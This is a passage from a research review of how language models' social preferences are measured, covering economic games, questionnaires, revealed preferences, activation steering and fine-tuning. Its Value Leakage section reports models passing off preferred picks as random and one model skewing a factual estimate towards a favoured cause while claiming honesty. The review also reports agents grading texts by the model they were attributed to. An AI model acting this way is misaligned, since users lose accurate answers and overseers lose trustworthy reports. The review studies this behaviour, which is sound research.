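Different weights can still lead to the same choices, so Abels and colleagues also used the weights from the elicitation tasks to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, and compared the predictions with the models' actual choices. In the last round there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a difference. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game,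 where they kept their own earnings high and their partner's low. Gemma's choices differed in the same direction, but by less.

The public goods game provides the clearest evidence, because a selfish player in the other two games often has a reason to behave well. Suppose the collective-risk game has a threshold of 10 tokens, the partner contributes 5, and players who miss the threshold have a 90% chance of losing the tokens they kept. A player who contributes 5 of their 10 tokens keeps the other 5 for certain, while a player who contributes nothing keeps 1 on average. Contributing also protects the partner, but it isn't evidence of altruism because a selfish player would do the same.

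### Could the partner explain the gap?

The partner in these games was a script, and the prompt stated its rule. Depending on the rule, the partner always contributed the same amount, copied the model's previous choice, or punished a low contribution for one round. The partner's choice in the last round depended only on earlier rounds, so a model that knew the rule had no reason to fear exploitation or hope for a reward. False expectations about the partner therefore probably don't explain the gap.

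But disclosing the rule may itself have caused a gap. A partner that follows a stated rule sounds like a program, and a model may give less to a program than to a person. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, for example, the DeepSeek model offered another AI far less than a person when the stakes were high. Abels and colleagues do not print the game prompt, so it is unclear how human the partner sounded. A known rule also makes the game resemble an optimisation exercise, in which the expected answer is the one that earns the most. The term "profit-maximising" seemed to have a similar effect on o3-mini in the trust game.

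The partner's behaviour may also affect a model's estimated altruism, because the formula has no term for reciprocity and some of the scripted partners contributed nothing. A model that gives only to partners who give will seem less altruistic when paired with those partners. Researchers could check this by sorting the last rounds by the partner's contribution. If a model contributes little even when the partner contributes 10, reciprocity cannot explain its behaviour.

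A stronger test would offer the model the same payoffs outside the game. When the partner's contribution is already fixed, the last round of a public goods game is equivalent to a dictator game. In the example above, the model chooses among eleven pairs of payoffs, from 14 for itself and 8 for the other player to 10 and 16. A researcher could present these pairs as a menu, once with a person as the recipient and once with a scripted partner. If the model chose 10 and 16 with the person but 14 and 8 with the scripted partner, the recipient's identity would explain the difference. If it chose 10 and 16 both times but still contributed nothing in the game, the cause would be the way the game presents the choice.

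The difference in environmental concern may have a simpler explanation. In the elicitation tasks, tokens went to an organisation with a stated environmental cause or towards retiring European emission permits. In the games, the environmental outcome was a number of experimental units with no calibrated physical meaning. A model could give more weight to a stated cause than to an abstract score without being inconsistent.

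Each game also had only one description, so the size of the gap might change with the wording.

### When the model has an assigned character

Abels and colleagues then prompted each model to take on 24 characters, one at a time. One character cares only about its own material outcome, and another cares equally about its own and other people's. The table compares the weights that some of these characters should have with the average weights they estimated from the models' choices.

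| What the character should value | Intended weight | Elicitation tasks | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money, not the partner's (*a*) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The partner's money, not its own (*a*) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Only money (*m*) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Only equality (*q*) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Other things than the environment (*n*) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Both settings recover an assigned altruism share *a* of 0 or 1 quite accurately, so it is unlikely that the elicitation tasks always produce an *a* near 0.5 or that the games always produce one near 0. The two settings therefore seem to bring out different behaviour when the model is not assigned a character.

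The last row suggests something similar for the environment. The prompts for those characters didn't tell the model to disregard the environment, but only left it out. The 0.21 in the elicitation tasks may therefore be what remained of the models' usual concern for the environment, which hardly appeared in the games. The 0.21 could also be an error of the elicitation method, which recovered only 0.63 when the intended weight on money was 1.

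The games have measurement problems too. When the character cared only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Intermediate weights were harder to recover. Across the games, the average estimate was 0.47 for characters who should have put a third of their concern on money and 0.48 for those who should have put half on it. A company that tells an agent to balance profit and environmental harm in a particular proportion can't assume the agent will use that proportion.

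Abels and colleagues also used the assigned characters to test whether one game predicts another. They took all the parameters estimated in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict choices in another. For comparison, they calculated what a perfect planner with the intended preferences would do. The transferred parameters predicted the chosen action at least as well as this planner in most cases, and slightly worse in a few. The collective-risk game was the best source of predictions for the other two, perhaps because it shares an immediate cost with one and a danger of collective loss with the other.

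Abels and colleagues conclude that choices in games contain information that the elicitation tasks miss. This is probably right, but they tested the two kinds of prediction under different conditions. The elicitation tasks failed to predict choices in the games when the models were given no character, whereas the models were given characters when choices in one game were used to predict choices in another. The prompts for both games then contained the same description of the character, which should make behaviour more consistent. The comparison with the perfect planner also leaves out predictions from the elicitation tasks.

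Correlating the estimated weights across characters gives a fairer comparison. For money and the environment, estimates from another game correlated more closely with the weights than estimates from the elicitation tasks did. For altruism, the elicitation tasks did about as well as another game for Gemma and Qwen. So the elicitation tasks are weak predictors of altruism mainly when nobody has told the model what to care about, and researchers most need a test in that case.

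### Questionnaires that agree with each other

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of models. It compares 17 models' scores on three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and moral values, with what the models did when asked for practical help. Questionnaires differ from games and dilemmas, but all three are short tests used to infer how a model will behave in other tasks.

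The models' answers were moderately reliable. When Jung and colleagues reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 human participants did. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. Reversing the answer scale, so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B then kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire.

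The scores also agreed with one another as psychological theory predicts:

| Scores compared across 17 models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | 0.47 |
| Respect for authority and benevolent sexism | 0.43 |
| Concern for fairness and hostile sexism | −0.37 |

Benevolent sexism means praising women as pure and in need of protection, while hostile sexism means accusing them of seeking control over men. Jung and colleagues treat the three correlations as evidence of convergent validity.

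That evidence is rather weak. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test, and none of these does. The first two would pass a one-sided test, which is defensible because Jung and colleagues had predicted the signs. Both tests assume that the models are independent, but four are sizes of Gemma 3 and four are sizes of Qwen 2.5. The agreement between sexism and racism scores could also come from post-training. A model taught to reject any offensive statement about a group will score low on both questionnaires, whatever it does in other tasks.

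Jung and colleagues then compared each score with a practical task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in American cities to users who differed only in stated race, and the researchers checked whether the models recommended better-off areas to white users. For moral values, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

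The questionnaires did not predict behaviour in the practical tasks. For moral values, the correlations were at best weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less biased on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. In the housing task, the larger models within a family tended to show more bias, although they scored lower on the racism questionnaire.

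One explanation, from Jung and colleagues, is that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a safeguard that a request for a letter does not. A larger model may also reproduce more of Chicago's existing segregation, even if it rejects every racist statement, because it has presumably learned more about who lives in which part of the city.

The failure to predict is hard to dismiss, but it was measured imprecisely. The comparison included only 16 models, because one could not follow the instructions. If the true correlation were 0.3, about 13% of samples of that size would still have a correlation of zero or less. Each trait also had only one practical task. A count of stereotyped words may be a poor measure of sexism, in which case even a good questionnaire would fail to predict the count. Still, the results do not justify choosing a model for recruitment work because it scored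 well on the sexism questionnaire. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found a similar pattern in people who played economic games.

Tests can also suggest a bias that does not appear in decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word-association task but did not systematically favour men when selecting candidates for those jobs. Since tests can either overstate or understate a bias, subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score would not correct the errors.

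### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A model's preference might be real and consistent and still not affect how well the model works. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first had each model make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another, or enacting one of two policies. They used these choices to estimate a score for every outcome, assuming that a model picks the higher-scoring outcome more often when the gap between the two scores is larger.

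The models' choices were highly consistent. Zhou and Ackerman used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the estimation, and the predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and outcome type. Predictions could not be this accurate for a model that chose at random or contradicted itself.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two texts was better, without knowing which outcomes the prompts had used.

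If the preferences acted as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome would usually win. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

A result like this could mean that the models always write as well as they can, or that the judges can't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both explanations by showing that other changes to the prompt led the models to write text the judges preferred. Stressing the importance of the competition and urging the model to perform well produced text that won 76.8% of comparisons. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

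One control complicates the conclusion that outcomes do not motivate models. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no sponsor. The models evidently took into account what their work would pay for, at least when the cause was bad enough. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the drop in quality may be a milder form of refusal. The result doesn't show that finer preferences in a model's ranking, such as for one nationality over another, affect its work.

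A model could also have a genuine preference and still show no incentive effect. A conscientious translator may care which charity receives a prize and still translate equally well for all of them. A model may also treat the sponsor as fictional, since a writing competition described in a prompt probably is. The experiment is good evidence that models don't quietly work harder for the nationalities or policies they rank highest, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they could choose the outcome directly.

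In a related study that Zhou and Ackerman summarise, Slama and colleagues (2026) did find an effect on more direct choices. The models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### What a model says it values and what its choices imply

A simpler way to learn a model's priorities is to ask the model. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the priorities models described with those implied by their choices in four simplified medical problems. In each case, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it stated how likely the disease was.

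A decision of this kind depends on the relative costs of different errors. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected costs are

diagnosing = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm
ruling out = *p* × cost of a missed case
deferring = a fixed cost.

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5. A model that minimises its expected penalty will diagnose the disease when *p* is above 0.5, rule it out when *p* is below 0.125, and defer in between. With enough cases, a researcher can infer the relative penalties from the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues did this for each model and also asked the model to state its penalties. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched those implied by its inferred penalties and by its stated ones.

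| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred error penalties described every model's decisions better than the stated ones, though only slightly for Llama. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm. Asking the models for the penalties again alongside a specific patient did not reliably help.

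Part of the inferred costs' advantage comes from the method. Yamin and colleagues appear to have checked these costs against the same decisions they inferred them from, which doesn't test prediction. Some models also deferred in nearly every case. If a model defers 80% of the time, an inferred deferral cost close to zero will match 80% of its decisions without explaining how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. The low scores of the stated costs don't have this problem, so the conclusion that models describe their own priorities poorly is better supported.

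A second analysis by Yamin and colleagues comes closer to testing prediction. They told the models to use particular costs, then used each model's earlier decisions to calculate how much its performance should improve if it followed the instruction. The calculated and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. The models usually moved towards the costs they had been told to use, but often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way.

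The inferred costs were less useful when the prompt supplied the true probability of disease. This should have given the models better information without changing their priorities. But the models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly, so the calculated improvements had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual ones. Even preferences inferred from choices can therefore change when a prompt adds one relevant number to the same medical problem.

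### Where a preference does affect other answers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It looked for values that influence models' answers when they should not. In one experiment, models rated how much they favoured various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated more highly, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Their replies mostly presented the pick as random.

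The model's stated preference, a rating given in one conversation, predicted its behaviour in another, where the user's request left no room for the model's preferences. The two tasks are still closely related, since both concern the same activities.

Other experiments show that moral considerations can influence answers to factual questions. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run, where the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly stating that it was being honest.

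The giraffe experiment shows that the consequences of a model's answer can bias that answer, but this does not by itself validate a test of values. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the same shifts that the values were meant to explain, instead of measuring the values beforehand. The experiment therefore does not show that a researcher could have predicted the bias from the model's answers to moral dilemmas.

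The results also help interpret the failure of incentives in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. The model could secure the good outcome in the giraffe task just by writing a different number, whereas in the writing competitions it had to produce better work, which still might not win. The picks between leisure activities and the donation advice that Slama and colleagues studied are also direct choices. Preferences may therefore influence what a model chooses more readily than how well it performs a task. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues points the other way, since models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In that experiment, however, completing the task directly benefited the recipient.

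Testing a model with a direct choice does not guarantee a good prediction. Dividing tokens with a recipient and contributing in the last round of a public goods game are both direct choices about who gets how much, but the models in the study by Abels and colleagues treated them differently. Resemblance between the test and the later situation seems to matter, as with the charity collectors in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's study of people, and equivalent payoffs are only one part of that resemblance.

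Commercial agents provide a more realistic setting than a game. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade a file of texts. One language model had written all the texts, but the file attributed them to different models. Both agents gave higher grades to texts attributed to more capable models. Claude Code also graded texts attributed to Claude Opus 3 above those attributed to GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse in one of two sets of texts. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

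These were still staged tasks, and Betley and colleagues did not compare the grades with scores from games or dilemmas. Testing whether a game predicts how an agent behaves at work would require measuring both in the same system. A company with purchasing agents could have each one play the ultimatum game under the system prompt it uses at work, then compare its offers in the game with the concessions it makes to suppliers. The company would need several dozen agents that differ in model or instructions, because with only 16 it could easily miss even a moderate correlation.

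## What happens inside a model when it gives, and what training changes

Comparing a model's answers across tasks gives only indirect evidence of whether they have a common cause. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the cause directly by recording the model's internal activity while it answers and changing parts of that activity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026).

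The researchers asked the model to divide $100 with another player and to reply with a whole number. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability, instead of collecting many replies. The model gave 46.4% when the system prompt called it "a decision maker". Adding the word "generous" to the prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while adding "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%.

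### What one word changes inside the model

Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt in 32 layers. In each layer, it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model mixes many signals in the same numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few components from a large catalogue. Each component, called a feature, has a fixed direction *d*, which is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, and a strength *f*, which depends on the text:

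*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the model's original list, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. Zhang and colleagues used a catalogue with 64 features for each of the 4,096 numbers in the list, or 262,144 per layer. Features are easier to interpret than the original numbers because many respond to something recognisable, such as expressions of sadness.

To find the features involved in giving, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the model's list under the selfish prompt from its list under the generous one. They then measured how far this difference extends in the direction of each feature. If each list had only two numbers and the difference were (3, 4), a feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) would score 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and a feature at right angles to the difference would score zero.

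A high score might depend on one wording, so they repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts. The new pairs changed the amount of money, replaced the adjectives with "prosocial" or "egoistic", or reworded the instruction. They kept only features that scored highly in all nine pairs and always in the same direction. From these they selected the top 2,048, about one in 4,000 features. Most were in the middle layers.

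In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues set out to work out what these features represent by recording which were active on 90 questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and on 90 that require several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. They labelled the 327 features most associated with the first group "System 1" and the 328 most associated with the second "System 2", after the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking. They warn that the labels don't imply that the model thinks in these two ways.

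They also looked at which words each feature makes the model more likely to write. Among features that promoted words about strategy, two thirds promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", and one third promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

### Swapping activity between prompts

A feature's strength may differ between the selfish and generous prompts without causing the model to give less under the selfish one. Activation patching tests for causation by running the model on one prompt while replacing the strengths of selected features with those recorded under the other. If the model gives more on the selfish prompt when some features are set to their strengths from the generous prompt, those features influence the gift.

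Swapping all 2,048 features moved gifts strongly towards those of the other role, and swapping only the 655 System 1 and System 2 features did nearly as much. Most of the effect came from the System 2 features. Under the generous prompt, setting them to the strengths they had under the selfish prompt lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the System 1 features and 0.6 for an equally large random selection from the remaining features. The System 2 features alone therefore account for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

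Zhang and colleagues relate this pattern to theories that people need deliberate control to overcome selfish impulses. A simpler explanation is that the System 2 features partly deal with numbers. Mathematics questions contain many more numbers than sentiment questions, so features that help produce numbers would tend to be classed as System 2. One System 2 feature mainly promotes "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50". Changing these features could change the gift by making one answer more likely, regardless of what the model represents about the other player.

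### The same push in other games

Patching needs a matching prompt to copy from. For the last stage, Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the differences in the 655 features into a steering vector *s* for each layer, and added it while the model answered a prompt with no assigned character:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *s*.

A positive *α* pushes the model's activity towards the generous pattern and a negative one towards the selfish pattern. In the dictator game, positive values moved gifts towards an even split and negative values moved them towards zero.

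The same vector also changed the model's behavior in other games. Positive steering raised its contributions to a public good, its offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept, and negative steering lowered all three. As the investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering.

Three reasoning puzzles served as a control. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The ball costs $1, but many people answer $2. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to any of them, so it doesn't seem to change every numerical answer.

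This is good evidence that choices in several games have a shared internal cause in this model. Correlations between answers can't establish that, because two answers may rise and fall together for unrelated reasons. Even with a shared cause, generosity can still differ between games. The unsteered model gave away nearly half its money as a dictator but sent only a sixth of it as an investor, although the other player would have received three dollars for each dollar sent. Even an investor who expected nothing back and only wanted equal payoffs would send $25 of $100, leaving both players with $75. Researchers using only one of these two games would have described the model very differently depending on which one they chose.

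The shared cause is also unclear. In all these games, the generous or fair answer is the larger number, so a push towards larger amounts could produce the same results. The responder's role in the ultimatum game gives the most reason to doubt that the cause is generosity. A more generous responder should, if anything, accept smaller offers, but positive steering made the model demand larger ones. That fits a concern for fairness, or a pull towards "half", better than it fits generosity.

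The puzzles don't fully rule this out, because each has one correct answer and moderate steering may not change an answer the model is already confident about. A better control would be to ask the dictator how much to keep rather than how much to give. If steering works through generosity, that amount should fall.

Multiplying the gift can again help separate a concern for equal payoffs from a tendency to give half. A vector that represents equal payoffs should move gifts towards $20 when the multiplier is four and towards $80 when it is one quarter, while a vector that represents "half" should move gifts towards $50 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions and report that positive steering raised gifts. With a multiplier of four, this fits a concern for equal payoffs only if the unsteered gift was below $20.

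### Acting generous and being disposed to give

The vector comes from prompts that told the model what kind of decision maker it was. Adding it may have much the same effect as adding the word "generous" or "selfish" to the prompt, and persona prompts are known to change how models play. Zhang and colleagues have found a way to strengthen or weaken a role from inside the model, but they have not shown that the model relies on the same features when nobody assigns it a role.

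To test whether the features produce the usual gift, a researcher could give the model the neutral prompt, remove the selected features by setting them to their average strength over ordinary text, and see whether the gift falls from 46.4%. If it stayed the same, the usual gift must come from something else. Negative steering is a different test because it adds a selfish push as well as removing a generous one. A second test would check whether, across many neutral wordings, the model gives more when the features are more active.

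In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) avoided part of the problem that numbers pose. They had a language model write 50 dilemmas about matters such as volunteering and helping colleagues, then had Qwen 2.5 7B answer them under instructions to be altruistic or not. Their steering vector was the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of answer. It raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and it made the model cooperate more often in a prisoner's dilemma, where the choice is not a number. The question about roles remains open because the vector still comes from instructions to behave in a certain way.

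Steering in the opposite direction worked poorly. Moderate negative steering made Qwen only slightly more selfish, and stronger negative steering increased its gifts. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model, in which case a single scale from selfish to generous would describe the model badly.

*MetaSteer* (2026) also tested whether steering affects choices other than amounts of money. It applied one fixed intervention to the dictator game, the ultimatum game and 1,210 branching stories in which a model chooses actions, and outperformed the reference methods in five of six settings.

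In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) tried to steer one influence on giving at a time. He used the same Llama model as Zhang and colleagues to play the dictator. The prompts varied the dictator's age and gender, whether the dictator could take money, and whether the players would meet afterwards. The model calculated the final amounts correctly in only 571 of 1,000 replies. In those, it gave either nothing (35%) or half (65%). The option to take money made giving less likely and a future meeting made it more likely, while age and gender had no significant effect.

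Ma then calculated how the model's activity differed between female and male characters, removed what this difference shared with the other variables, and kept only the part that pointed towards giving half rather than nothing. He added this part to the model's activity at each of 31 layers, using 61 positive and negative strengths, and ran 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. The difference in giving between female and male characters was significant in 16.9% of the combinations. It was nearly always positive, even at negative strengths, and the strength had almost no correlation with the result. Ma takes this as a sign of complex interactions inside the model.

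The injections may have had no effect on the gender difference. Before any steering, female characters were slightly more likely to give, with an estimated coefficient of 0.21 and a standard error of about 0.19. If the true coefficient were 0.21 and steering did nothing, about 20% of repeated experiments would still find a significant difference, nearly always with female characters more likely to give.

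The design makes this explanation more plausible, because Ma kept only the part of the gender difference that pointed towards giving. In effect, he injected a weaker or stronger push towards giving, with nothing specific to gender left in it, and applied the same push to female and male characters. If it made both more generous, the difference between them might hardly change. His method can locate where the model represents a variable, but these results are weak evidence that it can control that variable's influence.

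### Training a model to have a preference

Steering lasts only while a researcher keeps adding the vector, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama and concluded that even general chatbot training can affect moral answers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) instead trained GPT-4o to follow preferences they had written as formulas.

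One copy was supposed to maximise its own expected earnings. The second was supposed to weigh its expected earnings equally with what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. Economists call this preference Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

All the training examples were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's choice. In one of them, both players earn 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 90 and a lone cooperator 34. A self-interested second player answers cooperation with defection to earn 90 instead of 81. If both players followed that strategy, a cooperative first player would earn 34 and the second player 90, an average of 62 across the two roles. Returning cooperation would earn them 81 in either role, so the Kantian player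 cooperates.

Each copy received 400 such examples, each with different payoffs and a worked solution. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues had first tried describing the two preferences in the system prompt, but GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates, and its choices varied little with the payoffs.

They tested the trained copies on prisoner's dilemmas and on two games that the examples did not include. In their trust game, the trustee either shares the gain or keeps everything. In their ultimatum game, the responder accepts or rejects an unequal split. The table compares the results with those of 112 people in an earlier study by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

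| Player | Cooperates first | Returns cooperation | Shares as trustee | Accepts unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 33% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, before training | 97% | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 55% | 56% |
| Trained to be Kantian | 98% | 89% | 88% | 49% |

In the game used for training, the second player's choices changed as intended. The self-interested copy never returned cooperation, and the Kantian copy usually did.

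The change carried over only partly to the other games. A self-interested trustee would always keep the money, but the self-interested copy shared it 55% of the time. The training carried over even less to the ultimatum games, where both preferences imply accepting every offer because a rejection leaves the responder with less. GPT-4o accepted most offers before training, but both trained copies accepted far fewer. When accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting 10, GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time before training, and the self-interested copy never did.

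The self-interested copy also always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own estimates of what others would do favored defecting. In one game, those estimates implied expected earnings of about 28 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues think the training examples may be responsible. To distinguish self-interest from other preferences, they had included many games in which cooperating first earns the most. The copy may have learned to cooperate first instead of learning to calculate which move earns more.

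Training on games affected answers about other subjects. The models rated how willing they would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The self-interested copy's average rating was 87.5 out of 100 when the passengers were the model itself and a coworker, but 20 when a family member replaced the coworker. The Kantian copy gave about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues regard the first pattern as self-interest and the second as treating everyone alike.

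The first pattern is that training changed the self-interested copy's answers, but not in the way the formula predicts. The model was a passenger in both cases, so a self-interested buyer should have preferred a car that protects its passengers. However, this copy rated its willingness to buy that car at 1 when riding with a coworker and 0 when riding with a family member.

The copies also set different prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Under instructions that stressed long-term profit, GPT-4o without the training set the highest prices and the Kantian copies set the lowest. Under instructions that encouraged undercutting, the Kantian copies often priced below the level that self-interested competitors would choose. These differences are tentative because there were only three runs for each pairing and instruction.

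### When the test becomes the target

If Lu and colleagues had tested only the second move of the prisoner's dilemma, their self-interested copy would have looked like a complete success. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

A model's score on these tests depends partly on the trait the test is meant to measure and partly on habits that matter only in the test, such as answering "half" whenever a prompt mentions splitting money. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so a model trained only on dictator games with the answer "50" can learn that answer without becoming more considerate elsewhere.

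Choosing between finished models causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose that across many models, the trait has a variance of 1, the test-specific habits have a variance of 3, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The expected trait of a model that scores *S* points above average is then

*S* × 1/(1 + 3) = *S*/4.

A company that picks a model scoring 4 points above average should expect it to be only 1 point above average in the trait itself. The other 3 points come from habits that helped on the test. Selection favours models that already have these habits but, unlike training, doesn't create them.

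Sun and Zhang steered Qwen towards forgiveness and had it play a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before. As they increased the steering, another language model rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving, but Qwen sent the partner less money. Its answers described rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps. A developer who used these ratings to choose the steering strength would have ended up with a model that trusted its partner less.

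To detect such a failure, developers need to measure the model before and after training on tasks they did not use for training or selection. The most useful tasks are ones where the trait and the likely habit lead to different answers. After training a model to split money evenly, for example, they could test it on the dictator game with a multiplier of four. They could also have it divide a refund between two customers during a longer office task that looks nothing like the original game. If the score on the training game rises by 20 points but behaviour in the new tasks hardly changes, the model has mostly learned how to answer the training game.

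Something other than the preference could still change the model's behavior on the new tasks. Lu and colleagues found that their training also made GPT-4o better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. The preferences might have caused this, or it might have come from practice on hundreds of worked solutions. Training another copy of the model on 400 arithmetic problems in the same format would help distinguish the two explanations.

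Manning and Horton used a similar control when they fitted simulated players to human choices in dictator games. One group of players varied in their concern for efficiency, self-interest and equality, and a second group varied in how much they liked a television comedy, taxidermy and swimming. If the second group matched the human choices as well as the first, the first group's match would not be evidence for the theory behind it.

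New tasks work as a check only until developers use them to choose between models. After that, developers are selecting models partly for how they do on those tasks, so they need other tasks for the check.

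## When a pattern of answers counts as a value

Researchers can agree on every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether it has values. Suppose a model splits the money evenly in the dictator game, whatever the amount or wording. One researcher might conclude that it prefers equality, and another that it is playing a fair-minded assistant. A third might say that prompts about splitting money tend to produce the word "half", and a fourth might claim only that the model will probably split evenly next time. Researchers can test these interpretations because they lead to different predictions.

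### Four readings of the same answers

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) treat consistent choices as evidence that a model has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a score such that the model tends to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that Mazeika's team made models choose between pairs of rather arbitrary statements and found that their preferences obeyed the basic axioms of rationality. One axiom is that a model that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Economists make a similar assumption when they estimate a player's aversion to inequality from its choices.

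If a utility function explains the choices, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often. Lazar and two colleagues tested this in a study called "Incoherent Values?". They turned each of 100 statements into a ladder of seven versions, each clearly better than the last, as when a policy helps more and more people. The models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. For the best models, better versions won more often, as they should, in 70–80% of cases. For GLM 4.5 Base, a model without post-training, the figure was 10%. (Lazar's post defines the score as the share of violations, but his comparison makes sense only if it is the share without them.)

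This counts against the utility reading, though sampling noise may explain part of it. If a model truly chose one version 50% of the time and the next 55% of the time, the observed rates from 20 trials of each would be in the wrong order almost a third of the time.

On the character reading, any values belong to a character that the model plays in response to its prompt and training. Lazar describes a theory that a base model mixes a vast number of characters and that post-training makes one of them, the assistant, dominant. If this is right, a new character should make different choices, and the same character should choose in a recognisable way across topics. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* offers some support. It reports a study of 18 models in which prompts could shift a model's measured personality and thereby change how it completed certain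 tasks. *Governing AI through character* points out that Anthropic's own judgements influence the assistant through the company's choice of principles, prompts and labels. The assistant's values therefore depend partly on the company's decisions.

A bias would count against this reading if it persisted whichever character the model played and if no recognisable character would have it. Order effects may be an example, since it is hard to imagine a person who prefers to save whichever group comes second in a list. In a study by Lazar's group, models were more coherent on statements that resembled their alignment training. Lazar suspects that elsewhere they revert from the assistant character to the base model's mixture of characters, but his group has not yet tested this.

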